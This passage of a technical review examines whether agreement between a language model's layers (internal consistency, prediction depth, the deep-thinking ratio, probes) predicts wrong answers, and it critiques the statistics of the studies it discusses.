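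Studies usually find, as expected, that layers agree more when the model's answer is right than when it is wrong. They differ on whether the gap is large enough to be useful, and almost none test whether agreement between layers provides information beyond final-layer confidence.

### Agreement as a voting weight

*Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* tested its measure on Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral 8×7B. The measure is the share of intermediate layers whose top answer matches the final one. All four datasets used true-or-false questions, half of which had the answer true. BoolQ tests reading, CoinFlip asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, and PrOntoQA and ProofWriter require three steps of deduction. Chain-of-thought prompting had the models write out their reasoning before they answered. The logit lens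 was then applied to each layer at the answer token, with the balancing described earlier.

Averaged over all models and datasets, wrong answers had lower internal consistency than right ones, and accuracy was higher among the more consistent answers. The paper gives no AUROC, so it is hard to tell how well the score would separate individual right answers from wrong ones.

The paper also found that written reasoning made the models more accurate but lowered their internal consistency, which limits how the score can be used. Within one style of prompt, more agreement between layers went with more right answers, but a user who compared average consistency with and without reasoning would pick the less accurate prompt.

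The main practical test compared three ways of voting on an answer. Each model generated 40 lines of reasoning per question. The plain vote chose the most common answer, while the other two weighted each line's vote by its top-two margin at the answer token or by its internal consistency. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four datasets. "Least-to-most" prompts have the model split the question into smaller ones first.

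| Model | Prompt | Plain vote | Margin | Internal consistency | Consistency with learned layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Chain-of-thought | 61.8 | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | Chain-of-thought | 68.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Chain-of-thought | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | Chain-of-thought | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Least-to-most | 69.8 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
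| Llama-2-13B | Least-to-most | 79.1 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Least-to-most | 78.4 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | Least-to-most | 83.1 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 84.4 |

The paper reports improvements of 1.8 to 4.9 points. Those figures match the gap between weighted voting and a single greedy answer with chain-of-thought prompts, so part of the improvement comes from voting itself. With the same prompts, weighting the votes by internal consistency added 0.6 to 1.7 points over a plain vote.

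Internal consistency's lead over the margin was smaller still, at 0.2 to 1.2 points, and it depended heavily on one dataset, ProofWriter. Mistral-7B scored 70.0 there with internal consistency and 66.8 with the margin, a gap that accounts for two-thirds of internal consistency's average lead on that model. With least-to-most prompts, the margin did better in three of the four models. Neither signal is clearly better on these figures, and the margin needs only the model's ordinary output.

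Small gains from weighted voting don't prove that the signal is weak, however, because the weights can only change the result when the vote is close. For one PrOntoQA question, Mistral-7B had to decide whether Polly, an invented creature called a jompus, is amenable. Its most consistent line of reasoning scored 0.875 and followed the stated rules to the right answer. Its least consistent line scored 0.656, relied on a rule that wasn't in the question, and reached the wrong answer. Even if every right line had scored 0.875 and every wrong one 0.656, the right answer would still have needed 18 of the 40 votes to win, compared with 21 in an unweighted vote.

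In five of the eight rows, including all four with least-to-most prompts, the learned layer weights accounted for most of the gain over the plain vote. Weights fitted only on labelled examples from PrOntoQA worked almost as well on other tasks, with averages at most 0.2 points lower, so the useful layers seem to be similar across tasks. But the margin uses no labelled examples, so its comparison with the last column is uneven.

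Weighting all layers equally probably works worse because many early layers contribute only noise. If a model forms its answer to a true-or-false question at layer 20 of 32, the 19 earlier layers agree with the final answer about half the time by chance. If their readings were independent, the number that agree would typically vary by about two layers. Neighbouring layers give similar readings, so the actual variation is larger. This makes it easy to miss an error that changes the answer in only one or two later layers.

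The paper also looked for a cause of the disagreement. In the middle layers, attention from the answer token concentrated on the question and the written reasoning. The feed-forward components that most strongly promote the final answer were mostly in later layers. The team suggests that the later layers don't fully use the information gathered in the middle layers, which would explain the disagreement. However, the evidence shows only where the attention and feed-forward activity occur. The team didn't alter either one to test whether consistency would change.

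### Similar paths to right and wrong answers

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*. They applied the tuned lens to five models: Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned version, Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct. The models answered multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets with a single letter and no written reasoning. At each layer, they compared only the probabilities of the permitted letters.

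Kim and colleagues plotted the average probability of the model's final answer across the layers, separately for right and wrong answers. The two curves were nearly aligned, staying low for much of the network and then rising abruptly at the same layers. Prediction depth, the layer after which the model's answer no longer changes, also had a similar distribution in both groups. They conclude that a model's answer becomes fixed at certain layers whether or not the model is uncertain, and that simple methods based on how predictions change across layers are unlikely to detect uncertainty.

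After the sudden rise, the average probability was consistently lower for wrong answers than for right ones. This difference lasts to the final layer, where an ordinary confidence score already measures it. The timing of the rise, which can be measured only from the intermediate layers, hardly differed.

The abrupt rise also shows the limits of the steady-refinement model in the theory section. In that model, every layer adds the same amount of evidence, and less certain answers take the lead later. If a few layers instead add nearly all the evidence, most answers take the lead in those layers, regardless of how certain they end up.

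Kim and colleagues also correlated prediction depth with being wrong for each model and dataset. They report that 97% of the correlations are positive and 80% are below 0.3, but in their table 81 of 85 (95%) are positive and 58 of 85 (68%) are below 0.3. By either count, wrong answers settled in later layers on average for nearly every model and dataset, though most of the correlations were modest.

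A correlation of 0.3 sounds useless, but it corresponds to a better AUROC than one might expect. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and prediction depth follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups. Let $d$ be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Then

$$r=\frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4}}, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

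where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A correlation of 0.3 gives an AUROC of about 0.67, and one of 0.48, which is about the highest in the table, gives 0.78. The average of all 85 correlations is 0.23, or an AUROC of 0.63. The lowest, −0.17, gives 0.40, so in that case an early settled answer was slightly more likely to be wrong.

The conversion also explains how the curves can look aligned even though nearly all the correlations are positive. At a correlation of 0.3, the averages are only 0.63 standard deviations apart, and the two distributions overlap by about 75%. That difference would be easy to miss on a plot, but it still provides a weak ranking of answers.

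These values are approximate because prediction depth is a whole number and tends to cluster around a few layers. They are also too low for tasks where a model gets most answers right. If only 10% of answers are wrong, a correlation of 0.3 requires a wider gap between the groups and corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77.

Kim and colleagues found that the gap in prediction depth between right and wrong answers tended to be larger on datasets where the model was more accurate, after adjusting for chance. The trend was statistically significant in two of the five models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and nearly so in a third (p = 0.06). The two larger models showed no significant trend. The team suggests that more competent models may learn to handle uncertain questions differently.

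Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 40% right, and half of those right answers are guesses. If it knows 80% of an easier set, it gets 85% right, and only about one in 17 of those is a guess. Even if the model processes both sets the same way, with known answers settling the same number of layers earlier than guesses, the measured gap between right and wrong answers will be almost twice as large on the easier set, because guesses make up a smaller share of the right answers.

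### Confidence read at each layer

Some simpler experiments take a confidence score from each layer separately, rather than comparing layers, and measure how well it predicts errors.

In an early study of this proposal, Brothers and colleagues had GPT-2 XL supply the last word of 330 English idioms. At every layer, they measured the negative log-probability of the word the model finally chose. This score visibly separated right from wrong answers, and the main figure, an AUROC of 0.92, comes from the last layer alone. The team describes the results as evidence that the speed at which predictions converge reflects uncertainty. But at the last layer, the score is $-\log p$ for the top word, which ranks answers exactly as top probability does, so the 0.92 measures how well final-layer confidence separates right from wrong answers.

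The test is also easy, because a score can do well just by distinguishing long prompts from short ones. Some prompts gave the model most of the idiom, such as "every cloud has a silver", while others were a single word, such as "green", where the expected answer was "light".

In two of the idioms, the model settled on the right answer at a late layer, but its confidence differed widely. After "pie in the", the lens showed "pudding", "mouth" and "pie" before "sky" became the top prediction at layer 38 of 48, and the model's final probability for "sky" was over 99%. After "never", the right answer, "mind", became the top prediction only at the last layer, with a probability of about 3%.

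*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* compares layers directly. Its score measures how closely a layer's normalised vector aligns with the output-matrix column of that layer's top token. The table shows AUROC at the last three layers for two school-mathematics datasets (GSM8K and AQuA) and two common-sense question datasets.

| Model | Layer | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | AQuA |
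|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Final | 0.749 | 0.608 | 0.523 | 0.503 |
| | One before | 0.692 | 0.565 | 0.508 | 0.529 |
| | Two before | 0.653 | 0.553 | 0.516 | 0.538 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Final | 0.754 | 0.628 | 0.613 | 0.765 |
| | One before | 0.753 | 0.589 | 0.552 | 0.696 |
| | Two before | 0.659 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.623 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Final | 0.712 | 0.691 | 0.746 | 0.756 |
| | One before | 0.743 | 0.687 | 0.737 | 0.779 |
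| | Two before | 0.628 | 0.655 | 0.677 | 0.629 |

The final layer was best in nine of the twelve cases. Its average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.65 one layer earlier and 0.61 two layers earlier. With the largest model, the second-to-last layer beat it by two to three points on both mathematics sets, AQuA and GSM8K. AQuA has only 254 questions, so that difference could easily be chance, and the GSM8K difference is based on fairly few errors because the model got over 91% of the questions right.

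These figures don't show whether combining the layers would help, because an earlier layer can be worse on its own and still contain information the final layer lacks. The score also doesn't measure disagreement, because two layers can each be confident in a different token.

Calibration changes less regularly from layer to layer. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, tracked it in several open models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found a phase in the upper layers that corrects the models' confidence. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* extended their analysis to classifying news articles as real or fake, and found the same phase in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. After an answer had formed in the upper layers, confidence first rose above accuracy, then fell in the last layers. On one dataset, Llama-3-8B reached 86.9%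 accuracy with a final calibration error of only 0.016. On a harder dataset, the three models had final errors of 0.17 to 0.29.

A correction like this can look like disagreement between layers when the model has not revised its answer. Suppose the last layers halve every logit. With two options, a confidence of 98% becomes 88%, and one of 88% becomes 73%. The top answers and the ranking of questions by confidence stay the same. The change would not affect internal consistency or prediction depth, but it would affect Jensen–Shannon divergence, even though the model was only becoming less overconfident. Earlier research cited by Joshi and colleagues traces some of this correction to particular components in the final layer, so it may affect most answers to some degree.

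The correction failed in the news experiment when attackers rewrote real articles in the style of tabloids and fake ones in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level on average, and calibration error rose by 0.23 to 0.35. Under the strongest attack, accuracy was between 31% and 41%, clearly worse than guessing, in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

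In a separate comparison of rewriting styles, sensational or emotional rewrites did nearly all the harm, and sober ones did little. The models may have treated an alarmist tone as evidence that an article was fake. GPT-3.5 wrote all of these versions, so its style may explain some of the effect. Such text might also make the models worse at any task.

The error is a problem for the proposal because it appears throughout the upper layers. On attacked articles, accuracy in those layers stayed at or below chance, while confidence stayed near 95%. The experiment didn't measure agreement directly, but layers that are this confident and so often wrong on a two-option question must mostly be giving the same wrong answer. Their agreement would reassure the user when the model is wrong, as in the earlier example of a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital.

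### Information that the latent predictions miss

A lens shows only what a layer would predict. The layer's vector may also contain information about whether the answer is right, and researchers can test for this by training a probe.

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained a linear probe at each layer of nine models to predict whether the next answer would be right. Across 16 datasets, probes at intermediate layers usually predicted best. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that probes on a 36-layer model that forecasts events also worked best at intermediate layers, 19 to 24. They reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

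A probe can find good evidence about whether an answer is likely to be correct in a middle layer whose latent prediction is still poor. This is consistent with the finding that confidence is most informative at the final layer, because the confidence score is computed by passing each layer's vector through the output matrix, which suits the last layer best, whereas a probe learns a separate direction for each layer.

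A probe has to learn that direction again for most tasks. Cohen and colleagues found that directions from different datasets were often nearly at right angles to each other, and that a probe trained on one dataset often did little better than chance on another. Probes did carry over well between three sets of mathematics problems. An untrained measure of disagreement needs no labelled data, which is its main advantage over a probe.

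Probe results also give a reason to doubt that comparing layers is necessary. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trained a probe on the vectors from the top three to five layers together and found no meaningful gain over using a single layer. The probe could have used differences between those layers if they had helped. But because it was trained on only a few layers, it could have missed a pattern spread over the whole network.

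The most favourable result for an untrained measure comes from comparing hidden vectors. In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) use the cosine similarity between each layer's vector and the last layer's. They first tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each layer's prediction and the final one, but it changed too irregularly from layer to layer for individual tokens. For each token, their method finds the layer where the similarity curve bends most sharply. It scores how little the similarity varied up to that layer and how steeply it rose afterwards, then averages the two scores. It combines the results for all tokens in an answer using attention weights from one head.

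The new score's AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 across four question-answering datasets and six Qwen and Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. In all 24 combinations of model and dataset, it was higher than the AUROC of every baseline, including semantic entropy, which samples several answers and checks whether they mean the same thing. The new score had almost no correlation with semantic entropy, so the two might work well together.

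Used alone, the stability score had an AUROC below 0.5 in 10 of the 24 combinations, and the steepness score was often close to chance. For Qwen-7B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the two scored 0.51 and 0.47 separately but 0.77 together. Bu and colleagues call them complementary. Adding two nearly useless scores can produce a good one if each contains the same noise with opposite signs, but the team did not test for this.

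The baselines included predictive entropy but not the top probability or the top-two margin of the answer, so it is unclear how much the vectors add to these signals, which take the least compute.

### Why the findings differ

The papers conflict partly because they describe similar facts differently. One paper reports that consistency separates right from wrong paths, and gives averages. Kim and colleagues stress how much the two groups overlap, but nearly all their correlations have the same sign as the first paper's result. A weak positive signal fits both sets of data.

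The choice of lens could explain some of the remaining difference. The voting experiments used the logit lens and balanced the answers at every layer, while Kim and colleagues used the tuned lens without balancing. A tuned lens tends to make uninformative layers agree with common answers. If the most common answer were "A", every final answer of "A" would seem to settle early, whether right or wrong, which would weaken the correlation with error. Neither team ran both lenses on the same answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

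Answer format also matters. Three of the four negative correlations in Kim and colleagues' data come from BoolQ, which has only two possible answers. Over five models, with and without the passage that the question is about, the BoolQ correlations average 0.06, compared with 0.25 for all the other datasets. The theory section gave a reason to expect this, since two layers that are both wrong must agree when there are only two options.

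Yet the voting paper found its positive result on questions with two options, including BoolQ. The written reasoning may explain why, since it often contains the conclusion before the model answers, and any layer can pick it up through attention. A layer that still favours the other answer suggests that the reasoning conflicts with the question, as it did in the example with the invented rule about jompuses. Without written reasoning, the model has to work out the answer within one pass, and a late change may only mean that this took many layers. Some experiments on long reasoning traces even find that late changes correlate with right answers.

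The measures also respond to different events. If every answer forms around layer 20, prediction depth will be near 20 for most of them, right or wrong. Internal consistency still varies, partly because of noise in the early layers and partly because of brief reversals in the later ones. The learned layer weights can separate the noise from the reversals, which may be why the weights helped so much.

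Models differ enough that a threshold set on one would be unsafe to use on another. On SciQ, a set of science questions, prediction depth correlated with error at 0.48 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in its instruction-tuned version and 0.10 in Mistral-Nemo. On the second round of ANLI, an adversarial test of whether one sentence follows from another, the correlations in the same three models were 0.17, 0.32 and 0.46 respectively, which reverses their ranking. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

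None of the main comparisons held final-layer confidence fixed, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Without that control, a layer score can look informative even if it adds nothing to final-layer confidence. Suppose final-layer confidence has an AUROC of 0.75, and the layer score is only a noisy copy of it, with a correlation of 0.6 among right answers and among wrong ones. The copy will have an AUROC of 0.66. With balanced classes, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.27 with error, which is higher than the average Kim and colleagues found.

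*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project, compared an uncertainty score based on layers with the model's final probability. It tracked the rank of the next token through the layers of Qwen3-0.6B and combined three features of that path into the score. Over 32,453 tokens, the layer score had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for final probability. Among tokens with a final probability between 0.4 and 0.6, final probability did better, with an AUROC of 0.837 compared with 0.601 for the layer score.

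Neither comparison is conclusive, because the layer score tracks the rank of the token that actually came next. A user would not know that token, and using it partly builds the answer into the score. The AUROC of 0.837 is also suspiciously high. If the probabilities were well calibrated and evenly spread over that band, accuracy would rise only from 40% to 60% across it, giving an AUROC of about 0.57. The much higher figure suggests that the probability may also be that of the true next token, since a true token with more than half the probability must be the model's top choice, which makes the model's answer correct.

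## Late-settling predictions in long reasoning

In short answers, a prediction that settles late is slightly more likely to be wrong. But in long reasoning, where responses often ran to thousands of tokens, Chen and colleagues found that those with a larger share of late-settling tokens were more often right. They interpret late settling as a sign of effort and call these tokens "deep-thinking tokens".

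### The deep-thinking ratio

The *deep-thinking ratio* is the share of generated tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of layers:

$$\mathrm{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\{\mathrm{SD}_t \ge \lceil 0.85\,L\rceil\}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\mathrm{SD}_t$ is the settling depth of token $t$, the first layer whose prediction comes within 0.5 bits of the final one by Jensen–Shannon divergence. In GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, a token counts if it settles at layer 31 or later. (The printed algorithm has 1 − 0.85 in place of 0.85. This looks like a slip, because most of the network would then count as late.)

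When the model ends up nearly certain of a token, the divergence falls to the threshold of 0.5 bits at the first layer that gives this token a probability of about 29%. A threshold of 0.25 bits would require about 58%, and one of 0.75 bits about 10%.

The ratio's correlation with accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. For GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation was 0.96 with a threshold of 0.5, 0.82 with 0.75, and 0.01 with 0.25. It stayed above 0.9 when the start of the late layers was moved anywhere between 80% and 95% of the model's depth. Chen and colleagues suggest that the lowest threshold includes too many tokens that took little computation. The theory gives no reason to choose 0.5 in advance, so anyone applying the ratio to a new model would need some marked answers to check that the threshold works.

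Chen and colleagues show the settling pattern for one GPQA answer. Words such as "and" and "is" settled in fairly shallow layers, as did the formatting around the answer. Tokens after "+" or "=" settled late, and so did the result, "13", when it first appeared. When the model repeated "13" later in the answer, it settled in earlier layers.

### Correlations with accuracy

The main experiment covered eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The models answered questions from GPQA-Diamond and three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025), with 25 responses per question. For each variant and benchmark, Chen and colleagues sorted the responses by their ratio into five equal bins, calculated each bin's accuracy, and correlated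 accuracy with the ratio across the bins.

They did the same with several simpler scores. Self-certainty measures how far the model's output probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response.

| Score | Average correlation with accuracy | Negative correlations (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.683 | 2 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | 3 |
| Shortness (token count with the sign reversed) | 0.594 | 3 |
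| Negative entropy | 0.571 | 4 |
| Average log-probability | 0.527 | 5 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 | 10 |

The ratio has the highest average, but it beat self-certainty in only 20 of the 32 cases. Both of its negative correlations were on AIME 2024, at −0.657 for Qwen3-30B and −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. In the Qwen case, all four confidence scores also correlated negatively with accuracy, and only shortness correlated positively (0.869).

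Shortness compares better with the ratio than its average correlation suggests. All three of its negative correlations came from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, where longer responses were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. Over the other seven variants, shortness averages 0.75 and the ratio 0.67. Dropping a variant after seeing its results is unfair to the ratio, though. That variant also provides the best evidence that the ratio doesn't just measure length, because the ratio's correlations there were positive on all four benchmarks (0.305 to 0.976), even where longer responses did better.

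*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) also found that length is hard to beat as a filter for reasoning traces. In a comparison of AIME traces that controlled for the question, discarding those above 10,000 to 12,000 words was already a strong filter, which left little room for more elaborate ones to do better. But accuracy collapsed when the limit was 5,000 words.

The table's results for two baselines, negative perplexity and log-probability, are inconsistent. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the negative average log-probability, so sorting by either baseline should put the responses in the same order and the same bins. Yet for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlations are −0.677 and 0.616. Five identical bins can't produce correlations that far apart, however one spaces them along the axis, so at least one of the baselines must differ from its printed definition.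 This doesn't affect the ratio's own correlations, but it weakens the claim that the ratio outperforms confidence.

### What the bins conceal

A correlation over five bins measures how steadily accuracy rises from bin to bin. It is a poor measure of how much accuracy rises, or of how well the score separates right responses from wrong ones. Suppose the five bins have accuracies of .50, .52, .55, .56 and .60. The correlation between bin number and accuracy is 0.99, but the correlation between bin number and whether a single response is right is only about 0.07, because every bin contains many right and many wrong answers. The AUROC is about 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

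The real data can look similar. In the GPT-OSS-20B test with a correlation of 0.96, the plotted bin accuracies lie between roughly 60% and 70%. If accuracy rose evenly over that range, the correlation across single responses would again be about 0.07 and the AUROC about 0.54. Kim and colleagues calculated their short-answer correlations over single answers, and these averaged 0.23. Compared across single responses, the short-answer signal may well be stronger.

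A correlation across only a few bins can also be large by chance. Two unrelated quantities measured at five points have a correlation above 0.5 about one time in five, so a single correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 is weak evidence. Thirty positive results out of 32 are unlikely to be luck, even allowing for the fact that the eight variants come from only four models.

If Chen and colleagues pooled the responses to all questions before dividing them into bins, some bins may also contain mostly easy questions and others mostly hard ones. They say that they follow Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), who studied whether longer reasoning makes models less accurate in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Gema and colleagues sampled five responses to each question, ranked them by length *within that question*, and then averaged the accuracy of each rank over all questions. Each rank contains one response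 to every question, so every rank has the same mix of easy and hard questions. Chen and colleagues describe dividing the sampled responses into bins by their ratio and do not mention ranking within questions.

Pooling responses across questions can produce a perfect correlation between the ratio and accuracy even when the ratio doesn't predict which responses to a given question are right. For example, a model might answer five questions correctly 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, with 25 responses to each, and every response to an easier question might have a higher ratio than any response to a harder one. Sorting all the responses by ratio into five equal bins would then put each question in its own bin, so the bins' accuracies would range from 30% to 90% and have a correlation of 1 with their rank. If the 25 responses to each question were ranked separately, with the top five from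 each question going in the first bin, the next five in the second, and so on, every bin would have an expected accuracy of 60%.

The better comparison depends on how the score will be used. A score that only detects hard questions can help someone decide whether to trust a single answer, but picking the best of many answers to the same question requires a score that can rank those answers.

### Selecting among samples

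Chen and colleagues tested the second use with a method called *Think@n*. The model generates the first 50 tokens of 48 responses to a question. The method calculates each response's deep-thinking ratio from those tokens, stops the 24 responses with the lowest ratios, lets the others finish, and takes a majority vote. It computes latent predictions only for the opening tokens, which avoids most of the computation needed for a whole trace.

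The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of a vote over all 48 responses and of votes over half of them, chosen using other scores.

| Model | Responses in the vote | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium) | All 48 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 |
| | Shortest half | 87.3 | 88.0 | 77.3 | 73.3 |
| | Highest self-certainty | 87.3 | 91.3 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
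| | Think@n | 94.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | All 48 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 63.3 | 67.8 |
| | Shortest half | 90.0 | 90.0 | 63.3 | 68.2 |
| | Highest self-certainty | 86.7 | 90.0 | 63.3 | 68.2 |
| | Think@n | 90.0 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 69.7 |

Think@n matched or beat the full vote in every case while generating about half as many tokens. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, it used 155,400 tokens per question, compared with 307,600 for the full vote. Think@n also beat selection by self-certainty in seven of eight cases. These results are the best evidence that the ratio carries some information within a question, since each vote covers only one question.

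The gains over the full vote are small, though. They average 0.9 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 2.2 for Qwen3-4B, and on a 30-question AIME set one question is worth 3.3 points. The baseline also varies between comparisons. With the same model and number of tokens, the full vote on AIME 2025 scores 92.7% in the main comparison but 90.0% in a second one. Stopping half the responses early saves about half the tokens no matter how one chooses them, so the natural control is a vote over 24 responses picked at random. The main comparison doesn't include one. Such a vote might score close to the full one, because a majority of 24 is often the same as a majority of 48.

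On AIME 2025, Think@n scored 94.7% with the first 50 tokens of each response, between 92.0% and 92.7% with 100 to 2,000, and 94.0% with the whole response. The standard deviations were mostly 1.3 to 1.6 points, so these differences may be noise. Chen and colleagues used this comparison to choose 50 tokens for the other experiments, which makes the AIME 2025 result in the table somewhat optimistic. It is still surprising that 50 tokens are enough. If about 16% of tokens settle late, the first 50 contain around eight such tokens, and chance alone would typically move the measured ratio by five percentage points. The opening also tends to be routine. For example, one response to a geometry problem began with a plan to parse the geometry and define coordinates.

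The votes also show that the binned correlations are a poor guide to practical value. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2024, self-certainty had a correlation of 0.924 with accuracy, compared with only 0.533 for the ratio, but the half selected using the ratio was better.

Output confidence can be a stronger filter than these baselines suggest. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu et al. (2026) use only the model's confidence to discard weak reasoning traces, either during generation or afterwards. With 512 samples, they report up to 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025 and up to 84.7% fewer tokens than completing every trace and voting over the answers. These are best-case results with over ten times as many samples, so determining which method is better would require testing both on the same samples.

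### Why the sign reverses

The results on long reasoning and short answers differ partly because they concern different tokens. Researchers studying short answers read the layers at the answer itself. In a response of 4,000 tokens, the answer may take up three, so the deep-thinking ratio depends almost entirely on the text before it. A correct response could have many late-settling tokens in its calculations and still end with an answer that settles early because the model is copying a result it has already written, as with the second "13" in the GPQA example. Chen and colleagues report only the ratio over the reasoning, but one could test this explanation by also measuring the prediction depth at the final answer in the same responses.

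Another explanation is that the ratio measures how little filler a response contains. If operators and new results settle late while connecting words settle early, a response that moves straight through its calculations will have a higher ratio than one that contains repeated restatements and doubts about earlier steps. Earlier research on decoding also found that predictions changed in late layers mostly for content such as names and dates.

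Two responses by GPT-OSS-120B to the same AIME problem, which asks for the area of a rectangle inside a circle, fit this explanation. The correct response used 3,725 tokens and had a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong one used 27,724 tokens, had a ratio of 13.9%, and ended with the model giving 207 as a placeholder because it had found no solution. Multiplying these figures gives about 710 late-settling tokens in the correct response and 3,850 in the wrong one. The model therefore did far more "deep thinking" by total count when it failed, and the ratio was lower only because the wrong response contained so much other text.

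Chen and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B. On AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, higher effort made the model more accurate but lowered its ratio. They suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens, so each token needs less revision in the late layers, and they warn against comparing ratios between models or modes. Choosing between low-effort and high-effort responses by ratio would favor the less accurate low-effort ones, just as internal consistency would favor answers given without written reasoning.

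The filler explanation remains mostly untested. Comparing responses of the same length would remove part of filler's effect, and calculating the ratio over numbers and operators alone would remove more. If the link with accuracy survived both, late settling would reflect more than the mix of words. The low-effort results for GPT-OSS-120B suggest that length doesn't fully explain the link, but they don't test the effect of token type.

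The method used to read predictions from each layer could also contribute. Kim and colleagues used the tuned lens on short answers, while Chen and colleagues used an untrained lens, which applies the output matrix directly to each layer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) notes that an untrained lens measures how close a layer's vector is to a state from which the answer can be read directly. A number that the middle layers hold in another form would therefore count as late-settling, even if the remaining layers did little more than convert it to a readable form. Neither team tried both lenses on the same long responses.

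It is also doubtful that late settling always means hard thinking. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a proof about a related measure, the first layer at which the entropy of the latent prediction drops below a threshold. If a layer gives one token a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, its entropy is at most

$$H_b(\epsilon) + \epsilon \log(|V|-1)$$

where $H_b$ is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With a top probability of 95% and 128,000 tokens, the limit is about 1.13 bits. Any threshold above that will count the token as settled. The proof thus confirms that predictions which become concentrated early also settle early, which is close to true by definition. It doesn't show that the remaining tokens are difficult. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that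 when a model continues a repeated pattern, its prediction may emerge only in the last few layers, as "plasma" did in GPT-2.

The finding of Chen and colleagues may not extend to other measures of how deeply a model processes a response. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) used a different measure, and over 90% of responses fell within a range of 0.01, regardless of problem difficulty. A larger average depth in one model also brought no gain in accuracy on the problems tested.

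No independent team seems to have repeated the correlation experiment. In the closest follow-up, *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) object that the measure marks too many tokens to be informative by itself. Their own version is stricter about settling. It requires a token to come within 0.5 bits of the final prediction and stay there, so on the same readings it marks at least as many tokens as late. They also normalise each layer's vector before applying the output matrix, a step missing from Chen and colleagues' printed formula.

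Yauw and colleagues asked whether late-settling tokens are the ones that matter for the answer. They tested three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 200 problems each in mathematics, code, logic and common sense. For every token, they estimated the statistical dependence between its final-layer vector and the correct answer, and picked out the tokens with unusually high values. In the ten combinations of model and subject that had enough of these answer-related tokens, 63% to 94% of them settled late. But answer-related tokens made up only 1% to 10% of all late-settling tokens.

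Yauw and colleagues conclude that tokens important to the reasoning also take more computation. That follows only if such tokens settle late more often than the rest. If 80% of all tokens in a response settle late, then about 80% of a random selection will too. The low figure of 1% to 10% has a similar limitation, because the selection rule was designed to pick few tokens. The result does show that a high deep-thinking ratio can come almost entirely from tokens with no special connection to the answer.

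## Error detectors trained on patterns across layers

A single disagreement score reduces the differences between layers to one number, and the user must decide in advance whether a high value is a good or bad sign. Results for short answers and long reasoning were opposite on this point. The alternative is to record many differences between layers and train a classifier, on answers already marked right or wrong, to find which differences go with errors. Which layers differ, and in what direction, may matter more than the total difference.

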